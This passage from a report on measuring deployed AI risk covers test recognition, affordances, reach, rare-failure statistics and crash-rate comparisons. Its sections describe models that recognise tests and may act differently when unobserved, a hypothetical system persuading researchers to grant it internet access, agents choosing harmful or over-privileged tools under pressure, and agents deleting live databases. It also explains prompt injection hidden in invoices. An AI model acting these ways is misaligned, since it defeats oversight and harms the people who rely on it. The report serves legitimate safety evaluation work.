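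One objection is that only tests of the model itself are cheap enough to repeat and similar enough to compare across companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that evaluators could agree on a few standard scaffolds and test every model in each. That would make the results comparable, but a hospital with an unusual system would still have to test its own. Another objection is that companies already monitor their deployed systems, but the figures they collect, such as clicks and completed tasks, mainly show whether a system serves the company's aims. An interaction may count as a success even if the user accepted a wrong answer without checking it.

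### Models that recognise tests

Even a realistic test is hard to interpret if the model recognises it as a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect recognition. The newest model from each of the three companies with several closed models did best.

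These figures also depend on the setting. A question wording that worked well for one model could work poorly for another. The models also tended to judge real transcripts from Claude models as more natural than those from other companies' models. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

If models do act on it, they might behave well because they are under observation, or badly because they infer that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. An evaluator who suspects that a model recognised the test therefore doesn't know whether to adjust the measured rate up or down.

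*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, provides some evidence on this. In hazardous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible, the reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of episodes with a single response and 6% of episodes in which the model kept acting as the situation changed. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others. Two other models with published weights showed a difference in the same direction.

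This doesn't prove that suspicion made the models safer, because tasks with an obvious danger may both look more like tests and be easier to refuse. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer, then guessed that the test probably called for pouring a liquid, and poured it.

Developers can check for the problem by comparing tests with real use. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often in one set of safety evaluations as in ordinary use, except in the jailbreak test. The report warns, however, that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that do not reason in writing mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour did not clearly suggest they were unaware of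 being tested.

### Why a safe test cannot copy a dangerous deployment

A more realistic setting can make a test harder to recognise, but the test will still differ from deployment because evaluators have to keep it safe. For example, to see whether a model they don't yet trust would cause a blackout, they can only give it control of a simulated power grid, or of a real one with limits that prevent serious damage.

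The task itself can therefore give a model good reason to suspect a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks for which companies probably don't yet use models. In the worst case, a model with harmful goals could behave well except when it saw an opportunity for harm that no safe test would offer. It would pass any number of safe tests, and past conversations wouldn't expose it either if none of them offered such an opportunity.

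Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring behaviour on harmless tasks that share the relevant features with dangerous ones, then extrapolating to the dangerous tasks. Engineers similarly estimate a material's strength without breaking it. The comparison holds for many ordinary errors. If a model misreads long instructions in a simulated hospital, it will probably misread them in a real one. The comparison is much weaker for deliberate deception, because a model, unlike a material, might detect that it is being tested and behave differently once deployed.

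### Building the setting into the test

For most systems today, ordinary errors and misuse are easier to study than this kind of deception, and tests that match deployment more closely should help with both. To run the payments assistant in a replica of its payment system, the company must first decide what the replica needs to include. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose a process for this in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*. Before choosing tests, evaluators ask the people who will run, use or be affected by a system what matters to them, then turn the answers into things they can observe.

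Their example is an imaginary public rail operator with 1,000 employees. It wants an AI tool to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs as rail operations controllers, and a chatbot that personnel staff can ask about the applicants. The evaluators collect hiring policies, map the hiring process and interview staff and managers. They measure over-reliance because employees might depend on the tool too much and lose important skills. They also measure productivity, accountability and fairness to address other concerns.

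The evaluators record the results in a "Context Brief". They write that staff face many applications, have little time, and are starting to trust the top-ranked candidates by default. They also describe what could go wrong. Staff might accept a ranking because they are in a hurry, or the tool might select for skills that have little to do with handling disruptions on the railway. Finally, they list open questions, such as how often staff overrule the ranking and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application itself.

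Evaluators then use the brief to choose tests. They can check on a computer whether the tool ranks similar applicants consistently, but they have to watch people work to measure over-reliance under time pressure. The same ranking would do less damage in an office where staff read every application than in one where they read only the first ten, but a test of the tool alone would give the same result for both offices.

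*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate, from its second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of using the system. Benchmarks mostly measure first-order effects. To study second-order effects, the paper proposes field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system in a controlled environment over days or weeks, while researchers record what they ask and what they do with the answers. Field tests could also measure how often ordinary users encounter the failures that red-teamers find.

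Both proposals are still largely untried. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that an imaginary railway cannot stand in for a real one, that many organisations lack the necessary skills, and that organisations' internal documents are often incomplete or out of date. Schwartz and colleagues write that people see this kind of work as slow and expensive compared with benchmarks, and that no infrastructure exists for it. Neither paper compares such an evaluation's predictions with what later happened in a deployment. Those predictions would plausibly be better than a benchmark's, but nobody has shown by how much, or whether the improvement would justify the cost.

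### How often the setting occurs and what depends on it

Suppose the tests work perfectly, so that a company knows how its system behaves in every setting. To predict how often the system will fail, it also needs to know how common each setting is:

overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the failure rate in one setting, and each w is the share of tasks that take place in that setting. Model B, from the example above, took the forbidden shortcut in 10% of hurried tasks and never in calm ones. The same model, with the same test results, has an overall failure rate of 0.1% in a company where 1% of tasks are hurried, and 5% in a company where half are, which matches model A's rate.

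PropensityBench's results also need to be weighted by how often the test conditions occur in deployment. In its hardest version, o3 used the harmful tool in about 40% of runs, but in every run the safe tool was broken and the pressure kept growing. A company could check its records for how often its tools fail while a manager is demanding a result. If that happens twice a year, the 40% contributes little to the overall rate of harmful tool use, but if it happens every afternoon when the servers are busy, it could account for most of it.

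Even an accurate overall rate gives only failures per task, so the harm also depends on the system's exposure. A flaw in the rail operator's ranking matters more if the operator uses it to hire more people, or to hire controllers rather than office staff. A Context Brief may mention the number of applications and the importance of the job, but a test of the tool's behaviour doesn't measure either one.

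The shares can also change after the test. As the rail operator's staff get used to the tool, they may stop reading the lower-ranked applications, and a setting that was rare during the evaluation may become the normal one. The operator would then need new figures even if nobody had changed the model.

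## Affordances: the tools, permissions and freedom a deployed system has

A model that ranks job applicants can place a good candidate too low, but it can't stop a train. With different affordances, such as a connection to the railway signals, the same model could. Companies choose most affordances themselves, in settings files and user accounts, so listing them is fairly easy. But affordances may not be much easier to measure than propensities, because it is harder to work out what they allow a system to do, especially if the model is very capable.

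### What a model can do now and what it could come to do

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, define affordances as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system's environment offers it. They use the idea to separate three sets of capabilities:

- **Absolute capabilities** are everything a system could do given any affordances at all. A chatbot stored on a disconnected disk still has the absolute capability to chat.
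- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. A model that knows how to browse the web can't do so without an internet connection.
- **Reachable capabilities** also include what it could do after gaining further affordances from its present position. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers but could browse to an online calculator.

The absolute set contains the reachable set, which contains the contextual set. Capability evaluations are meant to measure the absolute set. Disconnecting a tool immediately shrinks the contextual set but doesn't change the absolute set.

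The reachable set is the hardest to know, because it depends on the model's skill as well as its surroundings. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only link to the outside world is a terminal that researchers use to talk to it. If it is persuasive enough, it could convince them to give it internet access. A list of tools is therefore a nearly complete account of what a weak model can affect, but only a minimum for a very capable one. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, this concern is no longer only hypothetical.

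Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to expand a system's affordances, including after release. (Their definition also covers how many people use a system and how far other systems have integrated it, which are better kept apart as reach and coupling. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses the word more broadly too.)

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, offer questions that a developer can answer about a particular deployment. Their appendix lists nine variables that affect its risk, and five of them describe affordances:

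| Variable | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Does the system carry out tasks or only answer questions? How many actions can it take in a row? Can it define new types of action? |
| Tool use | Can it browse the web, make phone calls, run code, control robots or keep a memory? |
| Depth of access | Can users reach all the model's capabilities? Can they retrain it? |
| Oversight | How closely does the provider monitor outputs, and can it filter some automatically? |
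| Global planning | Can the model see many users' interactions at once and plan across them? |

The other four are scale, restrictions on use, how general the application is, and changes to the model itself. The table has no units or weights, so two developers could complete it and still not know whose deployment is riskier. Shevlane and colleagues intended it as a list of things to adjust after a worrying evaluation. They warn that a sufficiently capable and badly aligned model could pose extreme risks even in a restricted deployment.

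### Access, permission and use

"Tool use" can mean that a model knows how to operate a tool or that it has access to one. A test may show that a model writes correct database commands, but whether it has the database password depends on the deployment. An old permission can therefore become dangerous without anyone changing it. If a company gave its assistant administrator rights when the model wasn't capable enough to use them, switching to a better model makes those rights usable.

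Read access, which lets a system retrieve information without changing it, is safer than write access but can still lead to harm. An agent that can read patient records and also send email can leak the records. The text an agent reads from outside sources may also contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document for the agent to follow. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) points out that the agent can act on such an instruction only if it has the tools to do so.

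An assessment should also count separately the permissions a system holds, those its task requires, and those it uses. Security engineers try to give a system only the permissions its task requires, a principle they call least privilege. A company that looked only at its logs would miss an agent's permission to delete the customer database if the agent had never used it.

Models sometimes use permissions they don't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks that a less powerful tool could complete, and most of them chose a more powerful one at a noticeable rate. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so less than 10% of the time. Many agents moved quickly to broader tools after a few failures, much as models did under pressure in PropensityBench. *FORTIS* (2026) reports similar behaviour under ordinary conditions. For example, when asked to act on several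 items, models picked a tool that covers many resources instead of using a narrow tool several times. The risk from an unnecessary permission therefore depends partly on the model's propensity to use it.

Finally, actions differ in whether they can be reversed. Stein cites incidents in which deployed agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. A company can restore a database if it has a recent backup, but it can't make exposed records secret again. Reversibility therefore depends on the deployment as well as the action, and a company can improve it by keeping better backups.

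### One coding model in three deployments

Suppose a company uses the same coding model in three ways. In the first, a programmer pastes code into a chat window and copies the answer. In the second, the model runs as an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a copy of the project. In the third, the agent has production credentials, the passwords and keys for the live system that customers use.

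| | Chat window | Sandbox | Production credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can read | Whatever the programmer pastes | The copy of the project | Live code and customer data |
| What it can change | Nothing directly | Files in the copy | Live code, data and settings |
| Who carries out the action | The programmer | The agent | The agent, unless a step needs approval |
| Effect of a mistaken "delete all" command | None until someone runs it | Loss of the copy | Loss of customer data |
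| How to undo it | Nothing to undo | Make a new copy | Restore a backup, if one exists |
| What to count | Share of answers that programmers run unread | Commands per task and attempts to leave the sandbox | Live systems it can write to, actions without approval, hours needed to restore data |

The model's absolute capabilities are identical in all three. In the chat window, a person has to run the model's code, but this protects the company only if the person reads the code first. If a programmer runs every answer without reading it, on a computer that holds production credentials, the chat model has much of the third agent's power, and no settings file records this.

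*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a social science study, provides a real example of a sandbox. Its appendix includes the permission file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It lets the agent read, write and edit files and run any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) without asking. It blocks web searches and the usual download commands, and it bars the agent's file-reading tool from folders where programmers keep passwords and keys.

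The file's five allow entries and eleven deny entries make it look stricter than it is, because one of the allow entries covers every shell command that the other entries don't forbid. A shell command can start a Python program that opens its own internet connection, so whether the agent is offline depends more on the sandbox than on the list of denied commands. If the company copied the file to the third deployment and turned the sandbox off, the unchanged entry for shell commands would let the agent reach the live database.

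### What public configurations reveal

Researchers measuring affordances across many organisations can't inspect each one's accounts, so they look for public traces. The largest collection comes from GitHub, a code-sharing website. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) studied agent "skills", text files that tell an agent when and how to do a particular job. From about 3.8 million files, they kept 887,568 that were usable, in English and related to work. They used a language model to score how similar each file's description was to 17,951 tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations.

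An occupation's score is the average similarity between its tasks and all the skills, with more weight on its more important tasks. Of 748 occupations, computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041. Lee and colleagues call this score "delegated exposure", using "exposure" as labour economists do. The score indicates which kinds of work people have prepared agents to do.

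Lee and colleagues' index provides little evidence about affordances. A skill for paying invoices doesn't record whether the agent has the bank password, whether a person approves each payment, or whether anyone has run the skill. Most people who publish skills are early adopters with technical expertise. The index's scores correlate more strongly with a measure of what AI could technically do (0.56) than with a measure of what people use Claude for (0.26), and Lee and colleagues conclude that the index captures agents' potential more than their current use.

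Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, examined permissions directly by scanning 3,171 public repositories (project folders on GitHub), 2,660 of which contained an agent setup with several components. In 67 setups (2.5%), the settings approved a broad class of commands in advance, such as any Python program. In 101 setups (3.8%), a skill gave similarly broad approval. Overall, 6.2% of setups had one or both. These shares depend heavily on the denominator, because many setups have no settings file where commands could be approved. Among the 533 setups that had settings or similar components, 12.6% approved a broad class of commands.

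Kapner and colleagues distinguish between a permission that appears in a file, what it means in the program that reads the file, and what happens in a real deployment. They measured the first, checked the second against documentation and did not measure the third. Their scanner mistakenly treated advance approval of "find", a command that searches for files, as approval to run anything, because "find" can launch other programs. A separate script they wrote to check the scanner made the same mistake. Claude Code's documentation states that launching programs this way still requires approval, so they removed 62 findings.

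Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, searched 6,145 agent configuration files for limits on permissions instead of broad grants. Fewer than 1% declared any limit, compared with 33% of the files that automate software testing and release on GitHub. This is weak evidence, because Madatha calls the detection software fragile and it correctly identified only 31 declarations. An agent with no declared limits may also have to ask before every action, which is Claude Code's default.

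### Which tools agents get

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in November 2024. A developer packages one or more tools in a program called an MCP server, and any compatible agent can then use them. Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, studied the supply of these tools by collecting 177,436 of them from 19,388 public servers. A language model sorted them into tools for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something outside the agent). Human checkers agreed with 81% of these labels.

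Action tools made up 36% of published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein also separated narrow tools, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency, from general ones, such as one that controls a web browser or a whole computer. General tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

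The share of action tools probably did rise, since it rose even faster among servers from registered companies, from 21% to 71%. The exact shares are less reliable. Download records existed for only 3,854 of the servers, and a download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent called its tools. Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has nineteen tools that read files and one that deletes them, each installation adds nineteen uses to perception and one to action, even if the agent only deletes files. The data also exclude private tools, which probably include many of the most consequential ones.

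### How much freedom agents get

An AI company can directly observe the tool calls made through its systems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) seemed irreversible.

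These figures probably overstate human oversight, because Claude often identified human involvement where there was none. Other errors could bias the figures in either direction. The researchers couldn't tell whether an agent's financial trade was real or part of a test, or whether a person reviewed the result later. They also couldn't link the calls into sessions, so they would miss harm that builds up over many small steps, each of which looks reversible. Irreversible actions also aren't necessarily serious, and the researchers give the example of an email to a customer.

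In Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, new users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. A later Anthropic study found that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and few people would want to approve every step for that long. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the agent's work between starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. That can work well when mistakes develop slowly, as when a program is heading in the wrong direction, but it is little use against a single command that deletes a database in a second.

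The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. If users were giving the agent more freedom at the same level of capability, a capability test would not have detected the change.

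*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents. It grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. Chat assistants are mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. Products of the same kind can also differ in a single important permission. ChatGPT Agent asks the user before it completes a purchase, while Perplexity's Comet browser carries on once the user has given it a task.

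Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, and a sandbox or similar isolation for nine. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented way to stop them. The index relies on public documents and developers' comments and involved no testing. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, though some of those products may have good undocumented controls. The index therefore partly measures how much developers disclose, and a company choosing an agent would have to check the controls itself.

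### Sixty read-only tools against one payment tool

A company that runs its own agent can combine evidence that these studies had to collect separately, because it has the agent's settings, the log of its calls and the records of the systems it touches. The company still has to turn this evidence into a measure. The simplest measure is the number of tools, but it ignores what each tool can do. An agent with sixty tools that can only read company documents, calendars and sales figures would score sixty times as high as an agent with a single tool that sends money from the company's account, even though only the second agent could empty the account.

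Counting only the tools that can write can misjudge which agent is more dangerous. Suppose one agent has sixty read-only tools and another has a single payment tool, so the counts are zero and one. The first agent is still more dangerous if its tools cover payroll, medical leave and stored passwords and it answers questions from anyone who emails it, while the second can pay only three regular suppliers, up to $200 a day. A tool labeled "read-only" can also leak data. A tool that fetches web pages changes nothing inside the company, but it sends the page's address to an outside server, and an agent can put a password in that address.

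The count also depends on how a developer packages the tools. A developer could merge the sixty into one "look up" tool with sixty options, or split the payment tool into separate tools for creating, scheduling and sending a transfer, without changing what the agents can do. A single tool that runs shell commands might replace all of them.

Tools can create dangers in combination that none of them poses alone. If the company merges the two agents, an attacker can hide an instruction in an invoice that gets the merged agent to send a payment. Neither original agent allowed this, since one couldn't pay and the other couldn't read invoices. The number of tools matters a little here, because each tool that brings in text from outsiders gives attackers another place to hide an instruction.

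Weighting tools by their power would help. MCP already lets developers attach hints about a tool's effect. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) goes further, with labels that give a tool's type of privilege and a score out of 10, such as 3 for a tool that writes and 8 for one that administers a system. The labels are meant to test whether agents then choose weaker tools, but an evaluator could use similar ones to score a deployment. A label describes the tool in general, though, and the same "write" tool is much more dangerous with a password for the payroll than with one for a test account.

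The company would learn more by recording, for each tool, which systems it reaches with its current credentials, the largest change one call can make, who has to approve it and how long it takes to undo. For payments, some of this reduces to a single figure. If the agent can send up to $5,000 at a time and 20 transfers an hour, and staff check the account every four hours, the most it can lose before anyone notices is

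$5,000 × 20 × 4 = $400,000

This figure is a ceiling, so calculating it doesn't require any estimate of how the model behaves. Hourly checks would lower the risk by cutting the ceiling to $100,000, and a daily limit of $20,000 would cut it further. However, the calculation assumes that the agent can't change the limits. If one of its other tools can edit the file that sets them, the ceiling is the account's full balance.

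## Reach: how many users, runs and chances for harm

The $400,000 ceiling applies to one company's payment agent. If a supplier sells the same agent to 5,000 companies, each company's ceiling stays the same, but a fault that each would have once in ten years happens somewhere among them more than once a day on average.

To estimate harm from a model's reach, an evaluator has to convert its users, copies and runs into opportunities, meaning occasions when a particular harmful behaviour could occur. Each money transfer is an opportunity for a wrong payment, and each conversation with a person in crisis is an opportunity for a dangerous reply. A run that writes a birthday poem adds to the model's reach but creates no opportunity for either harm.

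### From a rate to a number of events

If a behaviour has probability p at each of N opportunities, then

expected number of events = p × N

chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In the second formula, 1 − p is the chance that one opportunity passes without the event, and (1 − p)^N is the chance that all of them do. This assumes that the opportunities are independent, like separate rolls of a die. For a behaviour with a rate of one in a million, the results are:

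| Opportunities | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If a model fails about once in a million runs, an evaluator who ran 1,000 tests would almost certainly see no failures, but a service with ten million runs a day would have about ten every day.

The right formula depends on the harm. Ten wrong transfers cost roughly ten times as much as one, so a payments company needs the expected number of wrong transfers. If a single event could start an epidemic, the chance of at least one such event matters more.

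### What a clean test still allows

Suppose evaluators run a model 10,000 times and it never fails. The true rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough for the evaluators to have been lucky. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003

If a large number of test runs are all clean, meaning none produces a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. For a service that handles ten million runs a day, that would mean up to 3,000 failures a day, which is an upper limit and not a forecast. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the evaluators would need 30 million clean runs, as many as the service handles in three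 days.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars, where the worst harms need the most testing because they are usually the rarest. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, about the rate for human drivers in the United States in 2013. RAND puts reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on that measure.

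The rule of three also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real ones. If all 10,000 test runs were calm but people often use the service in a hurry, the limit of 3 in 10,000 applies only to calm runs.

### Forecasting failures that are too rare to test for

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing went wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a test by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that a model refuses 999 times may succeed on the next attempt. The researchers call a prompt's chance of success its elicitation probability, and they can estimate it by drawing many answers to the same prompt. For a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

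They then look at the prompts with the highest probabilities, which follow a fairly regular pattern. If the worst prompt's probability is 10^−k, k shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts works once in 100,000 attempts (k = 5), and the worst of 1,000 works once in 1,000 (k = 3). Since k has fallen to 60% of its earlier value, the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a k of 1.8, or a probability of 1.6%. The worst of 100,000 should have a k of 1.08, or about 8%. In practice, the researchers fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in a test set.

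They can then forecast the chance that at least one of N prompts succeeds:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each prompt. The chance can be high even if no single prompt works often.

For the main experiments, a language model wrote prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models from before safety training. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those of a simpler statistical method were too low 72% of the time. This matters because a low forecast could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

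The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer, which is closer to what a developer needs. With 1,000 test prompts, these forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. With a 20-fold error, a developer can still tell a risk of one in ten from one in a million, but not from one in a hundred.

The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues write that deployed models handle billions of queries a day, so a forecast from 1,000 prompts would have to extend at least a thousand times further than any they checked. They expect the pattern to continue, but in a related experiment their method overestimated the probabilities, and the error grew as the forecasts extended further. They also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, whereas real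 attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The method therefore helps account for a larger number of opportunities for harm, but not for a change in the setting.

### ChatGPT users in crisis

Companies rarely publish how often risky situations arise among their users. OpenAI did in October 2025, when *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as reported in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025). By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion, according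 to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows can't be added up because one person can show several signs. The last column assumes that the shares have not changed since 2025. STAT's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026) still used the October 2025 figures in April 2026.

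OpenAI warns that these shares may change materially as its methods improve, and that rare conditions are hard to detect without false alarms. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 healthy users would produce about 800,000 false alarms among 800 million users, more than the 560,000 in the table's first row.

These figures count chances for the model to respond badly, not how often it did. Many of these people would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, and a good reply may have helped some of them. Estimating the number of bad replies also requires the rate at which the model gives them. In OpenAI's published tests, each covering more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated GPT-5 model behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time on psychosis, mania and similar conditions (up from 27% for the previous GPT-5), 91% on self-harm and suicide (up from 77%), and 97% on emotional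 reliance (up from 50%).

Multiplying the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning by the 9% failure rate doesn't give a valid estimate of weekly failures, because OpenAI picked test conversations that were likely to make the model fail and states that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The 9% is also a share of conversations, while the 1.2 million are people, some of whom may have had many conversations that week. A failure isn't the same as harm either. In addition, the clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

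For real traffic, OpenAI published only relative improvements, not the rates before and after. It estimated that undesired responses about self-harm and suicide had become 65% less frequent. If one in 100 affected users received an undesired response, that would be about 12,000 people a week, and if one in 10,000 did, about 120. If the number of users grew by half and nothing else changed, the number of undesired responses would be 0.35 × 1.5 = 0.525 of what it was before the update, a drop of about 48% instead of 65%.

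### Crashes without miles

For ChatGPT, the missing number is the failure rate, while for self-driving cars the public often knows how many failures occurred but not how many opportunities there were for failure. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles but not how far the vehicles drove. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that crash counts therefore reflect both how well a system drives and how much it drives, and that the same problem affects any deployed AI system.

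Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage, so outsiders can separate exposure from propensity. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 16 crashes of its driverless cars in 2023 and 47 in 2024 that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. The cars drove more than four times as far in 2024, so the rate fell by a third, from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles. Someone who saw only the counts might conclude that the cars had become almost three times as dangerous.

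An early study of Waymo's crash rate, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2024), covered 7.14 million miles without a human driver. The researchers divided the company's reported crashes by those miles and compared the result with published estimates for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 55% lower for crashes reported to the police and 80% lower for crashes with any reported injury, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). The study covered enough miles to support conclusions about these fairly common crashes, but not about deaths. By the rule of three, even if there were no deaths in 7.14 million miles, the true rate could still be as high as 42 per 100 million miles, almost 40 times the human rate. Waymo reports that its total had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026, but the software changed as those miles accumulated.

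Counting the crashes consistently is also difficult. Companies had to report tiny scrapes that human drivers would ignore, and Teoh and colleagues judged that 78% of the 736 reports they studied described crashes too minor to involve the police. After removing these, they found 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on very few crashes. Fewer crashes caused injuries, partly because about half of the Waymo cars involved were empty, which reduced the number of people exposed to harm but didn't make the driving any safer.

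Even a crash rate per mile can mislead if the groups being compared drive in different places. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and six in its centre, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 60% of its driving in the centre has three crashes per million miles, so it looks slightly worse than human drivers. But human drivers with the same mix of suburban and central miles as the taxis would average 4.4 crashes per million miles (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6).

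*Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) made this adjustment for Waymo. It divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, calculated the human crash rate in each, and weighted the cells by Waymo's mileage. This raised the human benchmark in San Francisco by 10% to 47%, depending on crash severity. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7% fall to a 34% rise. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the average. Matching both place and time raised the human benchmark by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71.

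Both studies come from Waymo, and their adjustments mostly make the company look better. But Teoh and colleagues, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a large difference without those adjustments. Other adjustments might reduce the difference. About 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars also drove more on slow roads, part of their advantage could come from the roads, but nobody has published the mileage needed to check.

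For companies that publish no mileage, Jang compares the types of crash. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This comparison can include every company that reports crashes, and it suggests where automated driving differs from human driving, but it doesn't measure whether a company's cars crash more often than people do.

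AI agents pose an additional problem for developers because they have no obvious equivalent of the mile. A run may be anything from a single question to a whole day of programming. Counting runs would make an agent look more dangerous simply because its users gave it longer tasks. It is better to count the opportunities closest to the harm, such as transfers for a payment agent or deletion commands for a coding agent, and to record the conditions in which they occur. Adjusting for streets uses the same calculation as weighting failure rates by setting, described earlier, with parts of a city in place of hurried and calm tasks.

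### When the number of users is a poor guide

The formula for at least one event assumes independent failures, but copies of one model share the same weights and often the same instructions, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably make others fail too. Suppose two models each handle ten million runs a day and average ten failures a day. The first model's failures are independent, so it has about ten every day. The second fails only when a particular trigger appears, perhaps a change in the format of a widely used website. The trigger appears on one day in 1,000, and 10,000 runs fail that day. A support team that could handle ten failures a day might be overwhelmed by 10,000 at once, even if no damage spread to other systems.

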